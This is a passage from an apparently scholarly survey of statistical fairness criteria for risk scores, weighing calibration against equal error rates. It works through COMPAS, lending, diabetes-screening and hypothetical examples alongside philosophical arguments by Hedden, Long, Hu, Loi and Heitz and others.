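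Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data and on three datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model with more and more input features, recalibrating each one. As the models became more accurate, the total fell roughly in line with the equation. They then tried methods from two widely used fairness software packages and their own model, which penalized class imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another, and most also lost accuracy, which increased the total. On the COMPAS data, a penalty on imbalance among reoffenders eventually reversed the direction of the imbalance among non-reoffenders.

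Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side of the equation the "total unfairness budget." The name is somewhat misleading because the terms on the left can be positive or negative, so a violation against one group can cancel a violation against the other. A score that overstates group A's risk at some levels and understates it at others could have no net miscalibration. A small total therefore indicates little unfairness only if the separate terms are also small. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge the cancellation and say that it implies nothing about whether such offsets are ethically acceptable.

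Greater accuracy may also be out of reach. Besides outcomes that nobody can predict, Than identifies two obstacles. A model has few examples to learn from in a small group, so it can do worse there even when the data are clean and a perfect rule exists. A model too simple to represent the patterns in one group will also keep making errors on that group no matter how much data it gets.

#### Predictions of an amount

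When the outcome is an amount, calibration and balance can both hold even when predictions are imperfect. Elzayn and Goldin give an artificial example, restated here with medical costs. Suppose people's costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A tool predicts $2,500 for everyone whose costs will be below $5,000 and $7,500 for everyone else. One group makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to cost.

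The groups' average costs are $7,000 and $3,000, but people with the same prediction have the same average cost in both groups, and people with the same cost always get the same prediction. Both conditions hold because the tool never puts anyone in the wrong half and the groups differ only in the share of their members in each half.

The impossibility returns if a group's share of people only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and if average predictions for people with different outcomes never differ by more than the outcomes do. The example violates the second condition, since people with costs of $4,999 and $5,001 get predictions $5,000 apart. Many ordinary models pull predictions toward the average and may well satisfy it. For amounts, the total is also less closely linked to accuracy, and a more accurate model can have a larger total.

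### Keeping calibration and one error rate

One way around the theorems is to keep calibration and equalize only one of the two error rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show how to do this for scores, where equalizing one error rate means meeting one of the two conditions of class balance. Their method makes one group's scores less informative by choosing some of its members at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate.

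The more accurate tool described above, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, illustrates the method. Non-reoffenders average 0.18 in group A and 0.13 in group B. If a random 30% of group B get a score of 0.3 instead of their own, the average for non-reoffenders in group B rises to 0.18 and the groups match. But the average for reoffenders in group B falls from 0.70 to 0.58, while group A's stays at 0.82, so the gap among reoffenders doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. Nobody in group A benefits, and the mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.108.

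Sometimes even one of these averages cannot be equalized. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone the base rate, so the method cannot raise the average score for non-reoffenders in group B above 0.3. With the original scores of 0.7 and 0.2, non-reoffenders in group A average 0.38, which group B therefore cannot match. Equalizing the average for reoffenders also fails, because it would have to fall to 0.43 in group A, and giving everyone there the base rate would lower it only to 0.5.

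Pleiss and colleagues likewise could not equalize the average COMPAS scores of Black and white non-reoffenders while preserving calibration. On income data, they could equalize the error for men and women with high incomes, but the gap in the error for men and women without high incomes grew. The method did little harm only when predicting heart disease, where they equalized a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged and older people. The two groups' sums were already nearly equal before the adjustment.

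Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group, and that it randomly chooses whose information to ignore. A court that discarded a random 30% of defendants' records would have trouble defending the practice. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) avoids the random selection by giving each group its own information budget. However, Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the higher-error group's score cannot be improved, no calibrated method can equalize the chosen error rate with fewer errors than theirs, so a better way of choosing whose predictions get worse would not reduce the overall loss. They conclude that it may be wiser to pick either calibration or equal error rates, and that for COMPAS the most useful change would be better predictions for the group with more errors.

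### Accepting small differences

An auditor could tolerate small violations of calibration as well as of class balance. If each group's average score may miss its base rate by as much as the class averages may differ, Matsui Smola and Smola's limit on a calibrated score's average error triples. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a tolerance of 0.01 on both limits the average error to 0.15, less than half the score's average error in either group of the two-group example. A tolerance of 0.05 raises the limit to 0.75, which almost any score would meet.

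Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that tolerances like this make the impossibility much less important in practice. They first consider tools whose FPR, FNR and overall accuracy each differ between groups by at most γ. If the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that allow this is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

For base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 75%, but equal accuracy is much easier to achieve than equal PPV. A tool with an FPR and an FNR of 20% in every group is 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates.

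They found no such formula when they replaced accuracy with PPV, so they counted solutions by computer, using whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of feasible combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were more common when base rates were near 50% and when the PPV was high.

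A five-point gap between groups in the share of flagged people who reoffend can still conceal a substantial disparity. Suppose a tool flags 300 people in group A, of whom 240 (80%) reoffend, and 200 in group B, of whom 150 (75%) reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 240 of 300 = 80% | 150 of 200 = 75% | 5 points |
| FPR | 60 of 500 = 12% | 50 of 700 = 7.1% | 4.9 points |
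| FNR | 260 of 500 = 52% | 150 of 300 = 50% | 2 points |

The tool passes all three tests, and its FPRs are much closer than the original 36% and 8.6%. But people in group A who will not reoffend are 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B, and the tool misses about half of all reoffenders. Than points out that a fixed difference can hide a large ratio when both rates are low. Bell and colleagues also recognize this problem, noting that FPRs of 0.2% and 4% would pass a 5-point test, although the second is twenty times the first.

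They therefore used ratios in their experiments on real data, requiring each group's PPV, FPR and FNR to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They examined 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, drawn from data on exams, schools, loans, diabetes and the US population. For each combination, they looked for a set of people to flag that met all three requirements without lowering the PPV, which they capped at 70%. They found one for all but three combinations.

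This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search used the recorded outcomes. It showed that a suitable set of people existed, but not that a tool could pick them out without knowing those outcomes. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a tool. Suitable sets also sometimes existed only within a narrow range of sizes. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, the set had to contain 5% to 10% of the people, so a clinic using such a list would miss most people with the disease.

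### Calibrated scores with equal error rates for the flag

The theorems rule out a score that is both calibrated and balanced, and a flag that has both predictive parity and equal error rates. A calibrated score can still produce a flag with equal error rates, under conditions that Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) work out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a simple example with two groups of 50 people.

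| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged | 42 | 18 |
| FNR | 0 of 40 = 0% | 0 of 10 = 0% |
| FPR | 2 of 10 = 20% | 8 of 40 = 20% |
| PPV, used as the score of flagged people | 40/42 = 0.95 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Score of everyone else | 0 | 0 |

Because each flagged person's score is their group's PPV, the score is calibrated in both groups. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.55 gives the two groups equal error rates, even though their base rates are 80% and 20%.

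Predictive parity fails, so a flagged person's chance of having the outcome differs greatly between the groups. Class balance fails too, since the average score among people who have the outcome is 0.95 in group 1 and 0.56 in group 2. The equality also depends on the threshold. If an official raised the threshold to 0.6, the tool would flag nobody in group 2 and miss all 10 people there who have the outcome. The arrangement therefore works better for decisions with a fixed, known threshold than for a judge who weighs the score with other evidence. Reich and Vijaykumar can adapt their method to a range of thresholds, but fewer solutions then exist and the scores become less accurate.

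A calibrated score can produce a flag with equal error rates if, in every group, the share of flagged people who have the outcome is at or above the threshold and the share of unflagged people who have it is below the threshold. Better information makes this condition easier to satisfy.

The original two-group tool can meet the condition at a threshold of 0.5, but it would make considerably more errors. It would have to unflag about a third of the flagged people in group A and flag one in six of the unflagged people in group B, chosen at random in both cases. The FPR would then be 24% and the FNR 44% in both groups. These flags would result from calibrated scores of 0.70 for flagged people and 0.37 for unflagged people in group A, and 0.50 and 0.20 in group B. The number of reoffenders the tool misses would rise from 240 to about 356, and the number of people it wrongly flags from 240 to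 about 286. At any threshold above 0.5, the tool could satisfy both criteria only by flagging nobody, because with equal error rates at most half of those flagged in group B would reoffend.

With COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated, which Pleiss and colleagues had failed to do. The two results are consistent because Pleiss and colleagues required equal average scores, a stricter condition than equal error rates at one threshold.

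Reich and Vijaykumar measured the loss of accuracy more fully in a simulation of lending that used US survey data to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They equalized only the share of reliable payers whom the lender would approve in two education groups. This share had been 79.5% among people with more than a secondary education and 66.1% among the rest, and it became 72.7% in both groups. The lender's loss, a weighted count of its mistakes, rose by about 3%, from 0.517 to 0.532. The mean squared error of the scores barely changed, from 0.072 to 0.073. Also requiring calibration did not increase the lender's loss further.

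They also tried leaving out sensitive information such as demographic details, which is a common practice. This did worse for everyone, with a loss of 0.591 and approval rates for reliable payers of 60.3% and 51.8%. Under the equalized version, some reliable payers with more education lost loans they would otherwise have received, and because the method randomizes some scores, two applicants with identical records could get different decisions.

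## The case for calibration

Most defenders of calibration, including Northpointe, start with the person who uses the score. If 70% of men with a score of 0.7 reoffend but only 50% of women do, a judge has a reason to read that score differently for men and women, and a judge who doesn't will treat women as riskier than they are. Calibration within groups removes the reason to read scores differently. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* similarly argues that decisions based on a miscalibrated score are systematically less justified for one group than for the other.

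COMPAS passes this test fairly well for race but fails it for sex. Among Broward County defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were rearrested (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*). But fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that detained everyone with a 7 or more would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

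Medicine has the same problem. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on 18,000 US patients to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, without race. An estimated risk of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% for white patients and 1.6% for Asian patients. Screening is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.5%. At that threshold, the model would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit, and would recommend it for about 9% of white patients even though they could not.

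Adding race to the model corrected these errors, so calibration can require designers to use a characteristic that many people want a fair tool to ignore. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that using race in medicine may reinforce false beliefs about innate differences, and that this harm could outweigh the gain in accuracy. US courts also look closely at any official use of race.

### Coins in two rooms

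Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that none of the statistical criteria in the literature other than calibration is necessary for fairness. He imagines that each person receives a random coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best possible predictor uses the printed chance as the score and predicts heads for anyone above 0.5.

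In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The rooms then have equal base rates and calibrated scores, but they differ on every other measure Hedden considers.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
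|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| FNR | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 7 of 8 = 87.5% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
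| Share predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to a 0.5 chance of heads and so are harder to predict. The predictions do not depend on which room a person is in.

Apart from the arithmetic, the argument has two premises. One is that this predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room, and the other is that a criterion is not necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair predictor can violate it. Hedden denies only that unequal error rates amount to unfairness in themselves. He accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness, for instance when they arise because a tool uses group membership or a proxy for it.

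A critic could reject the first premise by saying that predictions about coins are too trivial to be fair or unfair, because nobody acts on them. Hedden replies that attaching payments to the predictions need not make them unfair to either room. He adds that if unfairness appears only when someone acts on a prediction, the unfairness seems to belong to the decision rather than the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scholars who resist this sharp separation between a tool and its likely use, and for them the coin case leaves out much of what matters.

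One could also object that rooms are nothing like races. Hedden agrees that the rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect anyone's coin, but says that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. This reply works against the view that a criterion must hold for every possible grouping of people, but it does not refute the more modest claim that error rates must be equal between groups that society has mistreated. Hedden also considers a version in which past injustice shapes people's characteristics before they are assigned to rooms, but the assignment is still random, so that version does not refute the modest claim either.

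The coin case also does not support calibration, which holds there simply because the scores are the true chances. Hedden's argument for calibration is the one about evidence, and he notes that it may support only the weaker form that Chouldechova uses. Whether 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the predicted outcome would then be a matter of accuracy, not fairness.

### One threshold for everyone

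A separate argument concerns the decision to detain. Suppose detaining a defendant does harm c, preventing a crime has value b, and the defendant has probability r of committing a crime if released. Detention then produces an average net benefit of r × b − c, which is positive when r exceeds c/b. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is above 0.5. The threshold is the same for everyone as long as b and c are.

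Any rule other than a single threshold is expected to prevent less crime with the same number of detentions. In the two-group example, suppose a court released one person from group A with a score of 0.7 and detained one person from group B with a score of 0.2 instead. It would detain the same number of people but should expect 0.5 more crimes on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that when crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, the single threshold is also best for each community separately.

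Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if people's risks cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the best rule with equal false positive rates detains everyone above a risk threshold, but the threshold generally differs between groups. The same is true of the best rule that detains an equal share of each group. When the thresholds differ, a court that follows either rule will release some people in one group while detaining people in the other group who pose less risk.

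*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that, for some other fairness measures, the best compromise between fairness and benefit may involve an upper limit, so that the decision maker prefers people who are less likely to succeed.

This argument relies on more than calibration. Using a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard only if the same score indicates the same risk, which requires calibration. But Corbett-Davies and Goel regard calibration as largely incidental. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. Such estimates will usually be calibrated, but many calibrated scores are much less accurate.

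The easiest assumption to dispute is that benefits and harms are equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detention may do more social harm in one group than another, and that a lender might use different standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Either could justify separate thresholds. The argument also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people, since the defendant bears the harm of detention while other people gain safety.

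Diabetes screening avoids that last problem, because patients themselves receive most of the benefit and bear much of the burden. If doctors screened everyone with a risk above 1.5%, they would fail to screen 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that both figures could be 0.7% if doctors screened white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. Some white patients would then have tests that were not worth the trouble, and some Asian patients would miss worthwhile tests, so it is hard to see who would gain from equalizing the rates.

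### Infra-marginality

Error rates usually differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. The threshold determines the margin, meaning the least risky person the tool flags. Error rates average over many people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this infra-marginality.

In the two-group example, the false positive rate is higher in group A only because 60% of its members have a score of 0.7, compared with 20% of group B. Suppose police start to enforce minor drug laws against group A and arrest 2,000 more people, all of whom score 0.2. The court releases them all.

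| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.7 | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 400 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Recorded base rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| FPR | 180 of 500 = 36% | 180 of 2,100 = 8.6% | 60 of 700 = 8.6% |
| FNR | 80 of 500 = 16% | 480 of 900 = 53% | 160 of 300 = 53% |

The error rates are now equal, and so are the average scores and the shares flagged. But the tool still flags the same 600 people in group A, including the 180 who will not reoffend. The only change for group A is 2,000 extra arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar hypothetical to argue that a false positive rate is a poor measure of how well a group is doing.

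They also show that worse predictions can reduce a false positive rate. In the Broward County data, they merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in each group the group's average score. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. The original scores ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. After the merging, the figure for Black defendants was 57%. Worse information about Black defendants therefore did not cause the original disparity.

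Infra-marginality is a weaker defense when there is no reason to expect a task to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones, probably because the systems had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. They consider it useful to compare error rates in that case.

### Estimated costs in Broward County

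In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downsides of using some of the other criteria in Broward County. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained a new model that did not use race to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, about the share who received a medium or high COMPAS score. The table compares each rule with a single threshold. "Low-risk" detainees are those the court would have released under the single threshold.

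| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal shares detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

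These are old estimates from one county, and they measure the effect of equalizing only one of the two error rates. Requiring equal false negative rates as well could not have made the increase in crime smaller. The percentages are relative to the crime expected under the single threshold, so they do not give the number of additional victims. The estimates also rely on arrest records, so any errors in those records affect them too.

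Corbett-Davies and Goel later considered a case where society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the single threshold at 25%. Equalizing false positive rates would then require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, but it also describes the threshold for white defendants as too strict, which fits only the lower figure.) White defendants with a 20% risk would go to jail unnecessarily, while Black defendants with a 30% risk would go free, and the resulting harm might fall mainly on Black communities.

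### Calibrated scores that discriminate

People can deliberately discriminate using a calibrated tool, and this is the most damaging objection to calibration as a test of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from ZIP codes alone because it wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods.

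Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. In the first ZIP code, half the applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the bank gives everyone there a score of 0.3. In the second, everyone has a 10% risk and gets 0.1. The mix of risks within each ZIP code is the same for both races, but 800 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the first, compared with 200 of 1,000 white applicants.

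| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of 10% | 600 | 900 |
| Approved using ZIP codes alone | 200 | 800 |
| Approved using each person's risk | 600 | 900 |

The scores are calibrated for both races because, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 default, as do 10% of those with a score of 0.1. But the bank turns away 400 creditworthy Black applicants and 100 creditworthy white ones, and loses the profit on those loans. A designer could accidentally do the same damage by leaving out income and credit history.

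A dishonest official can also favor a group by making its scores less informative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%, where 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. These scores are calibrated, yet the court detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

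Defenders of calibration mostly accept these examples. Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient, and he allows for further conditions on how a tool works internally. Corbett-Davies and Goel fault the bank for ignoring information that would have improved its estimates. That diagnosis seems right, but it makes much of a tool's fairness depend on accuracy rather than calibration. It also means that an auditor needs the underlying data, because an auditor cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether someone has discarded useful information.

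Error rates would give the auditor some warning here, but an ambiguous one, because they would differ by race even if the bank used each person's true risk. Among applicants who would repay, the ZIP-code rule approves 24% of Black and 84% of white applicants. A bank that used true risk would approve 73% and 94%.

A more direct remedy is to require calibration within smaller groups, which researchers call multicalibration. An auditor who looked separately at applicants with good credit histories in the first ZIP code would find that their 10% default rate does not match their score of 0.3. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that when each group contains only one individual, only the best possible predictor from the available information is calibrated for all of them. It also shows that more calibration of this kind need not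 make predictions less useful.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

The need to choose groups leads to a deeper objection. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration by race does not ensure that a score means the same thing for a Black person and a white person, because both also belong to many other groups. In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 8, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The table gives the actual probabilities, with equal numbers of people in each cell.

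| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, for white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is also calibrated for each combination of race and age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her probability is 80% given her race or age, 67.5% given her sex, and 70% given all three.

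A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone do not determine which one applies to that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that anyone who infers what Emily's score means from calibration by race assumes without argument that race defines the right group. If we knew the right group for everyone, we could look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration to interpret their scores.

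One reply is that calibration by race supports a more limited claim. A judge who knows only Emily's score has no reason to change the estimate on learning that she is white. This is true only until the judge learns her sex. Among women with a score of 8, the average is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. Among men with the same score, it is 90% for Black men and 95% for white men. A judge who knows that a defendant is a woman therefore has a reason to take her race into account, which calibration by race was supposed to prevent.

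Defenders could instead say that calibration protects groups by making a score mean the same thing, on average, for Black and white people. Hu thinks this is little comfort to an individual whose own score is misleading. Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, not with unfairness to groups or to individuals in general. Hu responds that statistics cannot establish this kind of unfairness either, because a tool that combines many facts about Emily does not treat her specifically as a white person or as a woman.

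Multicalibration would expose the problem in Emily's case, because it checks every combination of race, age and sex. Hu replies that some group will always remain miscalibrated unless the predictor is perfect, since one can define a group as the people about whom it is wrong. But nobody can identify that group before the outcomes occur. In Hedden's rooms, the people whose coins will land tails form such a group, and their existence does not make the printed chances misleading. A defender can reasonably require calibration only for groups that a decision maker could recognize in advance. Even that is demanding, because real data contain too few people with each combination of characteristics to check them all.

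Hu's critique applies to any attempt to infer fair treatment of individuals from group statistics, so it does not favor the rival criteria. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification, such as helping auditors find problems. The critique is most damaging to the idea that an algorithm passing a test for two races settles how to interpret each person's score.

### Whether miscalibration is discrimination

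Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether a miscalibrated score wrongs anyone depends on how people use it. They define unfairness as a kind of discrimination, which usually involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that leaves the group worse off if many people do it.

In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the probability that they will like a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch a film if the probability is above 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, following this rule with accurate scores gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob will therefore sometimes watch films he should have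 skipped or skip films he should have watched, so he does worse than Ann because he is a man. Loi and Heitz consider this discrimination.

Making the same number of mistakes for each group would not solve the problem. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but the men have a 10% chance of liking theirs and the women a 40% chance. Each mistake leaves men worse off by 0.8 on average and women by 0.2. Miscalibration is harmless here only if it never changes the user's decision.

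In the second case, a parole judge starts with a calibrated score but uses different thresholds for men and women, which makes both error rates equal across the two groups. The label "high risk" then corresponds to different rates of reoffending for men and women, so it is not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who is denied parole but would not have reoffended. Among prisoners who would not reoffend, men and women suffer the same average harm, so there is no discrimination by Loi and Heitz's definition.

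This result depends on which prisoners the average includes. Across all prisoners, the average harm is the false positive rate multiplied by the share who would not reoffend. In the two-group example, with a false positive rate of 24% in both groups, the court would wrongly flag 12% of all prisoners in group A and 17% in group B. Loi and Heitz recognize this, and show that a judge could equalize this average too without calibrated labels.

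A defender of calibration can point out that the judge's original score is calibrated in this case. The labels violate predictive parity, but Corbett-Davies and Goel already reject that requirement, for much the same reason that they reject equal error rates. Officials who want predictive parity can get close to it if the underlying score is good. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for choosing whom to flag and shows that the groups' PPVs will differ by at most 6 percentage points if no score is off by more than 3 points in either group.

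Loi and Heitz anticipate the point about the original score and reply that the label, not the score, determines whether a prisoner goes free. But under the judge's separate thresholds, a man and a woman with the same risk can receive different decisions because of their sex. Supporters of a single threshold would call that discrimination, but Loi and Heitz would not, as long as neither sex is worse off on average.

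## The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equal error rates start with the people who will not reoffend. In the two-group example, if a flag leads to jail, these people are about four times as likely to be jailed by mistake in group A as in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues observed that people in this position have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Every tool makes mistakes, but people who will not reoffend seem to have a claim not to face a higher risk of them because of their group.

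Calibration does not answer this complaint, because it compares people with the same score rather than people with the same outcome. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose that people who are alike in the respect that matters for justice should have the same prospects, whatever their group. This principle covers both comparisons. Their poster, *Fair equality of chances*, shows that it can lead to equal error rates if the relevant respect is the actual outcome, or to predictive parity if it is the decision. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare a harmless person with a high score to other harmless people or to others with high scores.

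### Whether belonging to a group changes anyone's risk

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that the complaint confuses a group's false positive rate with the risk its members bear. In Long's example, a fallible teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and each paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
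| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B (FPR) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in Section 1, where a B is just as likely to be wrong. Filbert can complain about the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had been in the other section. Long concludes that if a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to prefer another group, they have no grounds to complain of unfairness between groups.

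Long strengthens the point by making the teacher slightly harsher in Section 1. The teacher now gives 12 Bs there, 3 of them wrong. This raises the false positive rate in Section 1 to 15%, still well below the 40% in Section 2, but Filbert is better off in Section 2.

Long's example doesn't explain why papers that deserve an A get Bs so much more often in Section 2. If the teacher's mistakes depended only on what a paper deserved, A papers would get Bs equally often in both sections, and the Bs would be less reliable in Section 1. So either the section influences the teacher, which would give Filbert a reason to prefer Section 1, or the A papers in Section 2 look weaker. Long stipulates that the grading procedure is the same in both sections, so the second explanation must hold. Moving Filbert's paper to Section 1 would indeed change nothing, but students in Section 2 who deserve an A have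 more trouble showing it.

The philosopher Grant calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighborhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and failing to repay a loan. A poor person who will do neither has trouble showing that they differ from their neighbors. In the two-group example, the 180 people in group A whom the tool wrongly flags could be in this position. Their scores are accurate given their records, which resemble those of people who will reoffend.

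Grant's argument explains how a tool can treat identical records identically and still serve one group worse, but it is less clear that the argument requires equal error rates. The 60 people in group B whom the tool wrongly flags also have misleading records, and the tool serves each of them just as badly. Misleading records are more common in group A, which seems unfair mainly if disadvantage explains the difference. The argument therefore applies when poverty is the explanation, but not to Hedden's coins, whose labels have nothing to do with disadvantage.

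Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* shows that unequal evidence can matter even when an evaluator starts with the same estimate for everyone. Suppose applications from one group are easier to interpret. The evaluator's estimates for that group will spread out more, so more of its members will have estimates high enough to win places. But less informative records can also help a group. If a court flags only people with unusually high risk scores, fewer people from the group that is harder to assess will reach the threshold. The complaint of evidentiary unfairness is stronger when disadvantage makes harmless people look dangerous than when it only makes them hard to assess.

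#### The same argument against predictive parity

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, finds Long's argument forceful but thinks it works equally well against the rival criterion. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

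| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 = 90% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 = 10% | 48 of 480 = 10% |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 162 of 194 = 84% | 18 of 66 = 27% |

The error rates are equal, but an approved woman is much less likely to be qualified than an approved man. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names, and such a test would find no bias here. By Long's reasoning, an unqualified man can't complain that women benefit from a larger share of mistaken approvals, because his chance of approval would still have been 10% if he had been an unqualified woman.

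Lippert-Rasmussen adds that giving every man five extra points could narrow but not close the gap in reliability. If unequal reliability were unfair to men, they could still complain of bias while receiving extra points for being men, which seems absurd.

Predictive parity, which Lippert-Rasmussen calls calibration, fails in this example. A defender of calibrated scores could accept the example, since it concerns a yes-or-no judgment rather than a score. The example also doesn't establish that error rates must be equal. In a later version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

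Whether someone would be better off in another group depends on what stays the same when they switch. With a calibrated score and a single threshold, a defendant who keeps the same record gains nothing by moving from group A to group B, but one who knows only that they will not reoffend would much rather be in group B. Patty and Penn (2023) identify conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, where nobody would prefer the treatment another group gets. Long's premise that people have no such preference is therefore plausible only if one already assumes that the record stays fixed.

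### What officials cannot know

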